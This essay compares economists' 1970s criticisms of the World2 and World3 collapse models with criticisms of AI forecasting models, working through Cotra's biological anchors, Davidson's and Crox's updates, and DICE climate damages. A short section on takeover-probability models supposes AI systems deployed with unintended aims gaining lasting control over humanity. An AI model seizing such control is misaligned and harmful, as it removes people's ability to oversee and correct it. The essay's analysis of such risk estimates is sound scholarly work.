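# Economists' 1970s critiques of World3 and similar criticisms of AI risk models

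## What World3 and the AI models calculate

World2 and World3 are computer models of the world's population and economy. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published them in 1971 and 1972. In both models, growth ends in collapse during the twenty-first century unless people change their behaviour. *The Limits to Growth*, the short book that presented World3 to the public, sold about 10 million copies. The economists William Nordhaus and Robert Solow, and an interdisciplinary group at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex, replied that the modellers had guessed their numbers and that the collapse followed from the assumptions. They also objected that the models left out technical progress and the way people adjust to scarcity.

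People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar objections. Some estimate when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do, and others estimate the chance that AI systems will take power from people. These forecasts differ from World3 in both subject and output, which limits how far a criticism of one can apply to the other.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

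Both world models use system dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. Forrester, an engineer, had worked on automatic control before moving to the university's new management school. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, the method grew out of his work on a problem at General Electric, where employment at the Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell in a three-year cycle that the business cycle did not explain. Forrester worked through the plants' hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that these alone produced the cycle.

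A system dynamics model has two basic kinds of variable. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a glass. A flow is a rate that changes a stock, such as the water coming out of the tap. *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) uses the glass to explain feedback. The person at the tap watches the level and closes the tap as the glass fills, so the stock controls its own inflow. Suppose the person wants 300 millilitres and each second lets in half of what is still missing. The glass holds 150 millilitres after one second, 225 after two and about 263 after three. This is a negative feedback loop, in which the inflow shrinks as the gap closes and the level settles at 300 millilitres.

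A positive feedback loop amplifies change. An account with $100 at 7 percent annual interest earns $7 in the first year and $7.49 in the second, because the interest also earns interest. The balance doubles in about ten years.

The computer treats every stock with the same bookkeeping:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

The model then calculates the next flows from the new levels, and repeats. A single loop can be worked out without a computer, but Forrester argued that nobody can tell from the diagram or the equations how a system with five linked stocks will behave. Delays add to the difficulty. In one calculation in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), the amount of the pesticide DDT in fish keeps rising for more than ten years after people begin to use less of it, and falls back to its 1970 level only in 1995.

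### From World2 to World3

In June 1970 Forrester went to a meeting in Bern of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials who thought the world's problems had become too entangled for existing institutions to handle. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) recounts that he sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home and within a month had a second version to show the Club's members at MIT. Forrester published this second version, World2, in *World Dynamics* in 1971, and Nordhaus attacked it two years later. Wolfram's *World2*, a modern software version, has only five stocks: population, pollution, nonrenewable resources, capital, and the fraction of capital that goes to agriculture.

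Forrester had other work to finish, so a former doctoral student, Dennis Meadows, led the fuller study for the Club, using a model called World3 and money from the Volkswagen Foundation. Meadows presented the results in Washington on 2 March 1972, but Purvis points out in the essay *The Limits to Growth* that the full technical report came out two years after the book. The first reviewers therefore had to judge World3 from a popular summary.

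World3 had about three times as many equations as World2, according to *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a 2026 essay. Brian Hayes, who translated the program line by line for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), counted roughly 150. Of these, 12 update stocks, 21 set flows, and the rest are "auxiliary" equations, which carry information from one part of the model to another. The model also contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

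The book names five main quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two positive feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more of the goods used to build further factories. Deaths slow the first loop, and machines wearing out slows the second. The other links connect population and industrial capital. Industry uses up resources, emits pollution and supplies farms with tractors and fertiliser. As mines run down, extraction takes a growing share of capital. Hunger raises the death rate, while pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. World3 has a single generic resource, a single class of long-lived pollutants and no separate countries.

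Each link needs a number or a curve, and the evidence for these varied widely. For resource use, the team had two data points for 1970. World industrial output averaged about $230 a person. In the United States it was about $1,600, and the average American used about seven times the world average of resources. The team drew an S-shaped curve through both points and assumed that poorer countries would follow it as they grew richer, citing data on steel and copper consumption. They had very little evidence for the effect of pollution on length of life. They tried several curves, found that the model's overall behaviour hardly changed, and kept one in which a tenfold increase in pollution does almost no harm and a hundredfold increase does a great deal.

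Modellers also have to choose the form of an equation. In World3, food, health services, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy, and the modellers chose to multiply the four effects. Hayes points out that under plain multiplication, a complete loss of health services would reduce life expectancy to zero, whereas under addition it would only remove one contribution. World3 avoids the absurd result of zero by keeping life expectancy between 20 and 80 years.

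### The standard run

The central simulation, called the standard run, covers 1900 to 2100. It assumes no great change in human values or in the way the system had worked over the previous century. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, and the other quantities also roughly match the historical record. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources remain, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use.

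As resource use grows in World3, industry turns to poorer deposits, which take more capital to mine. That leaves less to invest elsewhere, until investment no longer replaces the machines that wear out. Industry then shrinks, and so do farming and health care, which depend on industrial goods. Population keeps rising for a while, because so many people are young and habits change slowly, and then falls as food and medical services run short. Meadows and colleagues called this pattern overshoot and collapse. They said they had chosen the most optimistic figure wherever they were in doubt.

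Doubling the stock of resources did not prevent the collapse. Industry grew larger, and this time pollution stopped it, with resources badly depleted as well. Simple arithmetic shows why a doubled stock buys so little time. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r each year, the stock lasts

T = ln(1 + rS) / r

years. At an illustrative 4 percent growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts 76.

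From these and other runs the authors drew three conclusions, which they placed near the front of the book:

1. If growth in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continues unchanged, the world will reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result is a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity.
2. People can change these trends and establish a stable condition that lasts far into the future and meets everyone's basic material needs.
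3. The sooner they start, the better their chances.

Meadows and colleagues insisted that the graphs were "not exact predictions" of any quantity in any year. They left the vertical scales off the charts and compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will rise and then fall, without knowing how high it will go. But they also wrote that, without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Hayes thought such blunt statements were hard to reconcile with the disclaimers. The two are consistent only if the shape of the curves is much more certain than their timing. Meadows and colleagues argued that it was, because the structure of the feedback loops matters far more to the mode of behaviour than the exact numbers do. Their warning would still hold if better numbers moved the collapse by thirty years, but not if they turned it into a gentle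 levelling-off.

### Models that date advanced AI

A compute-anchored model takes its date from the growth of computing. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, and researchers usually count it in floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters multiply compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute. For the largest training run of year t, this is

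C(t) = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecaster projects the three factors forward and separately estimates a requirement, R, the effective compute that would suffice to train an AI system of some stated ability. The forecast date is the first year in which C(t) reaches R. If effective compute now stands at C₀ and grows by g powers of ten a year, that date lies

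(log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C₀) / g

years away. Take some invented round figures. With 10²⁶ operations today, a requirement of 10³² and growth of one power of ten a year, the answer is six years. With half that growth it is twelve.

Nobody knows R, so forecasters commonly represent it with a probability distribution. The probability that the system arrives by year t is then the probability that R is no larger than C(t). Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which estimates requirements from comparisons with the brain and with evolution, has this form. The simplest version has no feedback, and the trend continues until it reaches the required level. Some later models come closer to system dynamics because they let AI speed up the research that improves algorithms, so that progress raises its own growth rate, like the interest in the bank account.

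### Models that estimate the chance of takeover

A takeover-probability model usually breaks the route to disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(takeover) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

For example, A could stand for people becoming able to build AI systems that plan and act in the world, B for people deploying such systems with aims nobody intended, and C for those systems gaining lasting control over humanity. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI multiplies more probabilities in the same way. Over several steps, small changes in each probability can change the result a lot. Five steps at 80 percent each give 33 percent, while five at 90 percent give 59 percent and five at 70 percent give 17 percent.

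Forecasters cannot estimate the probability of an AI takeover from past frequency, because none has happened. Growiec (2024) discusses how to quantify risks that have never materialised, among other questions, from an economic perspective in *Existential risk from transformative AI*.

World3 produces two hundred years of values for each quantity, and anyone can compare the earlier values with the historical record. A compute-anchored model produces a date or a range of dates for the arrival of a given level of AI. Critics can check its inputs, such as chip prices and training budgets, against past data, but they can test the date itself only once, because that level of AI arrives only once. A takeover-probability model produces a single number, and if no takeover occurs, the outcome is consistent with an estimate of either 1 percent or 10 percent. Omissions are also easier to identify in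 World3. If it lacks a feedback loop, a critic can point to the missing arrow in the diagram. In a product of probabilities, one of the factors may already include the human response to danger, so the critic has to find out what the forecaster had in mind when choosing it.

### Setting and testing the numbers

The savings account's interest rate is a parameter, a number inside the model that governs how strongly one quantity affects another. Estimation means deriving a parameter from data by a statistical procedure. Someone with twenty years of bank statements could estimate the interest rate by fitting a line to each year's interest against that year's balance. The slope of the line is the rate, and the scatter around it shows how uncertain the rate is.

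Someone who knows only an account's first and last balances might calibrate the interest rate by trying 5, 6 and 7 percent until the calculated final balance is roughly right. According to Resilience, a sustainability website, researchers calibrated World3 by resetting its parameters to fit present-day data, and the model still produced overshoot and collapse.

Validation means checking a model against evidence that wasn't used to build it. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, Gaya Herrington compared four World3 scenarios with later figures for ten quantities, including population, food and pollution. A good match with later figures is stronger evidence for the model than the standard run's agreement with data from 1900 to 1970, because the modellers already knew that data when they chose the model's numbers.

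Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's parameters or equations to see how much the result changes. For example, savings take about twelve years to double at 6 percent interest and about ten years at 7 percent. The MIT team did a sensitivity analysis when they tried several pollution curves.

### Earlier comparisons and the four charges

Some writers have connected *The Limits to Growth* with AI. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, a blog post from a project on whether people can know what to do about AI, likens the team behind the book to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post says both were dealing with a threat that was unprecedented in scale and could arrive with little notice. A reader commented that both groups take existing exponential trends very seriously. Neither the post nor the comment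 compares World3's equations with an AI forecast. *The collapse of complex societies*, an essay on Matthew Butterick's website, places "AI doomers" in an older tradition of technological pessimism that includes the book. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) instead considers World3 as a possible tool for studying the natural resources that computing and data centres consume.

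These links are too weak to show that the critics of AI models learned their objections from the critics of World3, and the similarity of their arguments does not imply influence.

Critics made four charges against World3. The first was that the modellers had no data and chose most of their parameters by judgement; Nordhaus titled his 1973 paper "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". The second was that the structure was fragile, so that moderate changes to the parameters or equations would turn collapse into something milder. The third was that the model left out substitution and technical change, by which people replace a scarce material with a plentiful one or learn to get more from the same amount. The fourth was that nothing in the model led people to change their prices, habits or policies in time as the danger drew nearer.

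## Nordhaus's charge of "measurement without data" and Forrester's reply

The charge that the modellers had no data began with World2. Nordhaus's review, *World dynamics* (1973), was a 28-page criticism of Forrester's book in the *Economic Journal*. The Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans interviewed both men while the review was still circulating privately, and published the interviews together in *On Growth* (1974). Nordhaus said he would speak mainly about World2 because it was the only model generally available. Forrester told Oltmans that several research groups had had a draft of World3 since the spring of 1972.

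Some of the criticism also applies to World3. Hecox (1976) writes in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the MIT team built World3 by extending World2 and dividing it into sectors, and that by the summer of 1971 none of their changes had greatly changed the forecast of crisis. Forrester said that the two books had essentially the same message. So a fault in the structure the models share counts against both. But the team chose World3's numbers separately, so a critic who says that nobody measured them has to check World3's own sources.

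### Koopmans's phrase

Nordhaus's subtitle, "Measurement Without Data", reverses the title of *Measurement Without Theory* (Koopmans 1947), a famous review of *Measuring Business Cycles* by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Burns and Mitchell collected long runs of figures, such as pig iron production and railway share prices, and reduced each business cycle in each series to a pattern of nine averages. They did not explicitly use supply and demand or any other equation for how people behave. Koopmans objected that nobody can decide which series are worth measuring without some idea of what causes the cycles. He compared the book to the work of Johannes Kepler, who found regularities in the planets' movements before Isaac Newton explained them, and he thought economists needed to find and explain regularities at the same time.

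Koopmans had accused Burns and Mitchell of "measurement without theory." Hammond (2009), in *Theory and Measurement at the National Bureau*, writes that the phrase seemed to sum up the difference between the Bureau and its rival, the Cowles Commission. Nordhaus, who was on the staff of both the Bureau and the Commission's successor at Yale, adapted it to accuse Forrester of having a theory full of numbers that nobody had measured. Most of his readers would have caught the allusion.

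### The argument

Two of Nordhaus's opponents quote the central passages of the paper. The chemist Ugo Bardi defends Forrester in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). The economist Steve Keen attacks Nordhaus's later work on climate in a 2021 article that Willer (2023), in *Testimony of Chuck Willer*, put before a committee of the Oregon legislature. From the passages they quote, the argument goes roughly as follows:

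1. World2 connects 43 variables through 22 nonlinear relationships and several linear ones. (In a nonlinear relationship the effect is not proportional to the cause.)
2. "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies."
3. Forrester did not test the assumptions or the predictions against evidence, and was content if they seemed plausible to him.
4. Most scientists would want a test of one or the other before they believed a model.
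5. So there is no good reason to believe Forrester's forecast that the world's material standard of living will peak in 1990 and then decline.

The fourth step requires a test of either the assumptions or the predictions, so Forrester could still defend a model built on guesses by showing that it predicts well. Bardi relies on this when he compares Forrester to Newton. Newton, too, started with a law that he found plausible rather than by fitting a curve to data. He worked out how planets would move if his law of gravitation were true, and got the ellipses that astronomers had observed.

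The comparison with Newton supports Bardi's point that where an equation comes from matters less than how it performs. But Newton could test his equation severely, because Kepler had already described the orbits precisely. Hecox reports that Forrester ran World2 from 1900 to 1970 to make sure that it followed the historical pattern. Population and industry both grew through most of that period, so a model with no limits to growth could also have followed that pattern. Nordhaus told Oltmans that World2 contained enough resources for four hundred years at the current rate of use. If so, resource scarcity can have had little effect on the run by 1970, and a good match up to that year is little evidence that Forrester had described scarcity correctly.

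### Birth rates and income

Nordhaus's most important example concerned population. He plotted birth rates against gross national product for several countries and added a curve for what he took to be Forrester's assumption. The curve appeared to contradict the data. He told Oltmans that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people become richer, whereas almost every empirical study had found that it grows more slowly.

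If affluence speeds up population growth, extra people absorb every gain in living standards, and in the long run everyone lives on the edge of starvation, as Thomas Malthus argued around 1800. If affluence slows population growth, economic growth helps relieve the pressure on food and resources.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied in the journal *Policy Sciences* that Nordhaus had made the wrong comparison. (Bardi thinks it probable that the *Economic Journal* refused to print a reply, but has found no record that Forrester asked.) Nordhaus's curve came from one part of World2, and he had drawn it by holding food, crowding and pollution constant. In real countries all of these change while income rises. Write b for the birth rate, y for income and c for some other influence on births, such as crowding, that changes along with income. The slope that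 appears in the data is then

db/dy = ∂b/∂y + (∂b/∂c × dc/dy)

The first term on the right is the effect of income alone, which is all that Nordhaus's curve showed. The second is the effect of the crowding that comes with higher income. Suppose that doubling income would by itself add 2 births per thousand people, and that the extra crowding would remove 5. A graph of the data would then show the birth rate falling by 3 per thousand, even though income alone raises it.

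Forrester and his co-authors then ran the whole model and plotted the birth rates it produced against income. According to Bardi, the result matched the general shape of the historical data. Myrtveit re-examined the question in 2005 and reached the same conclusion.

Forrester was right about the graph, because data in which all the factors change can't refute an equation that describes the effect of changing only one. But a match in general shape doesn't show that the equation is correct. Another modeller could assume that affluence itself reduces births and that crowding hardly matters, and get the same downward slope for the past. If people then grew richer while keeping crowding and pollution under control, population growth would pick up again in Forrester's version and slow further in the other. To choose between the two versions, someone would have to find places where income rose and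 crowding did not, and separate the two effects statistically, which is the kind of estimation Nordhaus had said was missing. Forrester was mistaken if he thought, as he told Oltmans, that the review's own data strongly supported his assumptions, because the data were also consistent with assumptions that lead to a different future.

Myrtveit (2005), in *The World Model Controversy*, describes the dispute as a mixed controversy over facts, theories, principles and values. The disagreement about birth rates was partly about principles. Nordhaus thought a modeller should justify each assumption with data before using it, whereas Forrester and his colleagues judged an equation by how the complete model behaved.

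The objection about the sign is harder to make against World3. Nordhaus told Oltmans that he thought the Meadows model made the same assumption. But Hecox writes that only rising industrial output per person lowers population growth in the model, and reports complaints that it ignored what vigorous birth control programmes could do in poor countries. By that description, World3 already contained much of the link between affluence and smaller families that Nordhaus wanted. Yet in *Lethal Model 2*, a review of the sequel to *The Limits to Growth*, Nordhaus (1992) still listed population growth that rises with income among the features that made economic decline inevitable in the model.

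Nordhaus also objected to how World2 treats production. He wrote that if the number of blast furnaces and ore fields both doubled, the output of pig iron would quadruple. Bardi again replies that Nordhaus was looking at one equation and ignoring its interactions with the rest of the model. That reply is less convincing here, because how much output a given set of inputs yields depends only on the production equation. If Nordhaus read the equation correctly, feedback from other parts of the model might hide the error but could not remove it. Forrester denied that Nordhaus had read it correctly. He told Oltmans that every point in the review rested on a gross error, such as a wrong unit of measurement or a variable that did not appear in the book.

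### Nordhaus's own runs

Nordhaus built a simplified version of World2 to find out how much the disputed assumptions mattered. He told Oltmans that when he replaced rapid population growth with zero growth, or with a slow decline, the model produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen.

Nordhaus also objected that Forrester had allowed for no technical progress. He summarised studies by the economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison as showing that the output from a given amount of labour, capital and land had risen by between 1.5 and 3 percent a year for a century. Forrester replied that he had counted scientific knowledge as part of capital because both build up and decay in similar ways, and that he had said so on page 53 of his book. Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, report that Nordhaus and the Sussex group each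 found the models so sensitive to the rate of technical progress that small changes in it could even prevent the collapse.

These runs are a stronger criticism than the count of unmeasured relationships, because a guess seriously weakens a model only if the result changes within the range that the evidence allows. The MIT team found that their result stayed the same whatever values they chose for their pollution curves. The population run is the weaker evidence because it used a simplified model and switched from rapid growth to none, a drastic change that removes one of the two loops driving the system. The result on technical progress is stronger because a small change was enough to alter the outcome, and economists had already published estimates of the quantity in question.

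Nordhaus also told Oltmans that anyone who builds a model as complicated as Forrester's has no hope of understanding it. He and James Tobin had studied population, resources and economic welfare with models of one or two equations, fitted to US data. Such models are easy to check, but they leave out most of the interactions between food, pollution and industry that Forrester wanted to study. Forrester thought that governments already rely on the models of the world in their officials' heads, and that these are probably no more comprehensive than his.

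### Data, estimation and validation

Nordhaus's charge of "measurement without data" could mean that the modellers used no data, estimated no parameters, or never validated the model, and these claims are not equally true.

Forrester did use some data. He checked World2 against the historical record and, according to Bardi, stated that he had calibrated it. But Nordhaus complained to Oltmans that *World Dynamics* did not refer to a single scientific study. If that is right, a reader who doubted one of the curves could not trace it to a source.

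The claim that World3 used no data is false. The team's curve for resource use, for example, started from real figures. Nordhaus himself acknowledged in *Lethal Model 2* that the modellers had "extremely carefully documented" their work, unlike most, and that they seemed to have calibrated some equations, including those for population. The Sussex group called some of the data insufficient but never said that there were none. Cassen and Cointe call the data "sparse and imperfect". Hecox adds that for some relationships, evidence on both sides was available, but the team did not make full use of it.

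Bardi reads Nordhaus's 1992 paper as a retreat from the accusation of 1973. The difference is partly a change of target, since Nordhaus had moved from World2 to World3. He also still objected in 1992 that nobody had tried to estimate the equations econometrically, meaning with the statistical methods economists use.

That complaint holds for both models. Forrester replied that statistics are only a small part of what people know about a society. He told Oltmans that the most important input to a model is descriptive information, the knowledge people gain by watching how others respond to pressure. This approach had worked well at General Electric, where he could use the plants' actual rules for hiring and layoffs. It works less well for the parts of World2 that bring growth to an end. Nobody had watched the whole world run short of resources, or live with pollution many times worse than in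 1970, so there was little experience to describe for those relationships. Some system dynamicists later came to agree with the economists. Bardi quotes a 2002 passage in which John Sterman calls it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data, or to do without statistical tools where they are appropriate.

Nobody had validated either model when Nordhaus wrote, since the modellers had compared them only with years they already knew about. In the RAND paper *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool, and that such models needed much more scientific work first. World2's predicted peak in 1990 did not happen, at least on the usual measure, because average world income per person kept rising. Herrington's comparison with later figures indicates that World3's forecasts for its first decades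 were more accurate.

An untested warning may still turn out to be true. Nordhaus acknowledged in 1992 that critics would have gone too far to say that the pessimistic scenario could not happen. He wrote that the dispute was ultimately empirical and that theory alone could not settle it.

### The same standard applied to DICE

Nordhaus later built his own long-range model, DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy), which joins a model of economic growth to a simple model of the climate. Economists use DICE and similar models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in money terms from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. DICE makes projections to 2100 and beyond, though in 1973 Nordhaus had asked whether anybody could take seriously a forecast of the economy for the next 130 years.

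To put a price on warming, the modeller needs a damage function, an equation for how much economic output is lost at each temperature. A common choice is

D = a × T²

where D is the share of output lost, T is the warming in degrees Celsius and a is a parameter. If a is 0.318 percent, two degrees of warming cost about 1.3 percent of output and four degrees about 5.1 percent. This value of a comes from Keen, who got it by comparing incomes and temperatures across American states. Keen did so to show how badly such a parameter can mislead.

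Economists have estimated climate damage in several ways, and Keen objects to all of the main ones. In an early estimate from 1991, Nordhaus divided the American economy by its sensitivity to climate. He put 3 percent of output in highly sensitive sectors such as farming, 10 percent in moderately sensitive ones, and 87 percent in sectors that warming would hardly affect, including manufacturing, finance, most services and mining. Keen points out that Nordhaus assumed these last sectors would be little affected, on the grounds that their work takes place in controlled environments, and that later studies kept the assumption.

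Other economists, including Robert Mendelsohn, predicted the effects of warming over time by comparing today's warm and cool regions. One of their studies found that 2.5 degrees of warming would bring average benefits of $145 billion a year by 2100, less than 0.1% of a $217 trillion world economy. Keen replies that Florida and North Dakota have similar incomes despite a temperature difference of almost 18 degrees, but that we can't infer from this what heating the whole planet would do. The states trade with one another and share one global climate. Forrester found a similar mistake in Nordhaus's graph of birth rates. In both cases, an economist treated a pattern in existing data as the effect of changing one variable.

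In *Climate Change Policy*, the MIT economist Pindyck (2013) criticises climate-economy models almost as severely as Nordhaus had criticised World2. He calls their treatment of climate damage "completely ad hoc", without foundation in theory or evidence, and considers the models close to useless for policy. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) argues that Nordhaus's DICE model cannot produce an economic collapse at any level of damage. In an interview published as Energi og Klima's *DICE a fundamentally flawed model*, one critic says that the modellers assume people will be better off in future however much damage there is. Economists had made the opposite complaint about World2, accusing Forrester of building the collapse into it.

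Nordhaus (2017), in *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming*, acknowledges that such models are hard to validate because they lack the probabilistic structure that standard statistical tests require. These tests check whether the gap between forecast and outcome is larger than chance would explain, so the model must specify how much chance variation to expect. A model that produces a single path for each quantity does not specify this. World2 was also such a model, so Forrester could have given the same explanation in 1973. In place of a test, Nordhaus looked at how much he had revised DICE between 1992 and 2017. The largest changes were in the economic parts, with sharp revisions to world output, damages and the social cost of carbon, and he concluded that the economic projections were the least precise part of such models.

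DICE is better than World2 in some respects. Keen could attack the 87 percent figure because Nordhaus had published a table showing which industries it covered. According to Nordhaus, *World Dynamics* had no such sources for a critic to examine. Nordhaus also kept revising his numbers, whereas in *Lethal Model 2* he found only seven changes to World3 in twenty years. And governments have to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, even without good estimates of the damage. Some economists therefore argue that a model is better than nothing, and that modellers can allow for their ignorance by assigning probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain parameter. Pindyck (2017) replies in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that this gains nothing, because if nobody knows how damage rises with temperature, the probabilities are guesses as well.

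In the Energi og Klima interview, the economist Dimitri Zenghelis offers a more modest defence, that models like DICE are valuable for their insights rather than their numbers. Forrester and the Meadows team said much the same of their own models, so anyone who accepts this defence of DICE should also accept it for World2. It probably helps DICE less, because the MIT team cared about the shape of their curves, while DICE is used to estimate the social cost of carbon. That estimate is a figure in dollars per tonne, and it is only as reliable as the damage function behind it.

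## The parameters of compute-anchored AI forecasts

Compute-anchored forecasts of AI also turn a few uncertain parameters into one figure, in their case a date. The best known is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when somebody would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

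Cotra's report is a good test of the charge that modellers like her have no data, because the numbers she chose can now be checked against several years of data. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thinks Cotra's median is no longer plausible and blames the error mainly on one parameter.

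### Trends, analogies and judgement

Cotra used the usual four inputs of a compute-anchored model: the amount of computation advanced AI would require (in her case, with 2020 algorithms), spending, the price of computation, and algorithmic progress.

The parameters for spending and price were based on measured trends. The computation available for training had grown at a steady rate for years, and companies' plans for data centres suggested that it would keep growing. Extending the trends still took some judgement, especially for spending, which depends on companies' decisions.

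Nobody had trained a TAI, so Cotra estimated the requirement by analogy with living things. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, describes six of these analogies, or "anchors":

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor is the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared.
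- The genome anchor assumes a network with as many adjustable weights as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors start from the brain's processing power and use experiments on AI to estimate how much training a comparable network would need. They differ in "horizon length", which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

The median was about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor, 10³¹ for the neural network anchor with the shortest horizon, 3 × 10³³ for the genome anchor, and higher still for the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain that the evolution anchor covers all animals throughout evolution, and that nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for nearly all of the total. Cotra gave the three neural network anchors 65 percent of the weight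 and the other three 25 percent, and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all six were far too low. She used data on brains, genomes and networks for the anchors, but could not derive their weights from data.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured algorithmic progress by re-creating six image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, from 2012, to reach the same accuracy, so the computation needed for a fixed result had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards TAI would be slower. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a well-defined test of image recognition, but nobody could yet do that for a transformative system, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. For several anchors she assumed a halving time of three years or more, and a limit of a hundredfold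 or a thousandfold on the total gain.

Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment. She also said that, of her model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

Cotra's model, like World3, did use data. Nordhaus had complained that *World Dynamics* did not cite a single study, whereas Cotra named her sources, said which number she trusted least, and gave readers tools for trying other values. But she based the compute requirement on analogies, and at least one of the rates came from a judgement that overrode the evidence.

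### Davidson's extension

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up its own development. He replaced TAI with full automation, the point at which AI could profitably do every task people were doing in 2020, given a year for organisations to adapt. The share of tasks AI can do, weighted by economic value, rises with effective compute. As AI takes over more research, algorithms and chips improve faster, and rising investment speeds this up further.

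Davidson's extension needed another parameter, the gap in effective compute between AI that can do a few tasks and AI that can do them all. In his central estimate, effective compute has to grow a hundredfold to take AI from doing 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent, and another ten-thousandfold to reach 100 percent. He based these figures on seven considerations, including how the abilities of AI systems change with their size and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, so his model also relies partly on biological analogy. According to Alexander, the extension moved the median from the early 2050s to 2043.

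### The check against later data

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch's newer data, and Alexander used the comparison to judge Cotra's report as well. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch's figures give about 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Their biggest mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 percent a year, while Epoch's figure is 200 percent, a tripling every year. They also made a smaller error by ignoring that training runs were getting longer.

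GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the median requirement in Biological Anchors was about 10³⁵. Closing that gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = 21.6 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, raises total growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and shortens the time to 13.1 years. This correction accounts for most of the ten-year difference.

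Hernandez and Brown's halving time corresponds to growth of about 1.7-fold a year. If Cotra had used it, the same calculation would give 18 years, which is better but still much too long. Alexander explains that measured progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements. The economists who used differences between American states to predict the effects of global warming had a similar problem, because their data were real but came from a different situation.

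The calculation is only a rough guide to the models. Counted from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches the requirement in about 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. The models gave later dates partly because their growth slows. Cotra limited the total gain from algorithms, and in Davidson's original settings the growth of physical compute drops to about 25 percent a year after 2029. Crox also reports different growth rates from Alexander's. The rate is 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model, which would make the answer about 30 years, and 12-fold in Epoch's data, which would make it about 11 years.

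### Crox's two changes

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Crox's own results are less favourable to the model, because he changed two things. Besides the growth rates, he lowered the amount of effective compute that full automation requires. He gives the original date as 2040, not 2043, and reports the effect of each change:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
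|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. To get the new figure, he worked forward from the AI systems of late 2024. He judged that they could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and development, put their effective compute at roughly 10²⁷ operations, and used Davidson's distance between partial and full automation to calculate how much more compute full automation would need. He had some evidence for the 2.5 percent, such as a set of tests in which AI systems scored as well as human researchers who had worked for about four hours. But he thought any figure from 1 to 10 percent was reasonable, and said the share was hard to ground empirically.

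The better growth data explain only about half of the shift, as Crox says. The rest came from a different judgement about the requirement. Crox called the change in data uncontroversial and the change in judgement debatable.

Even the first change involved some calibration. In Davidson's model, algorithmic progress depends on how fast research effort grows. Crox kept Davidson's assumption about the returns to research and raised the growth of effort to 2.4-fold a year, because 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3, the yearly progress Epoch had measured. Since Crox chose the growth figure to match Epoch's measurement, the match is not evidence that research effort really grew 2.4-fold a year.

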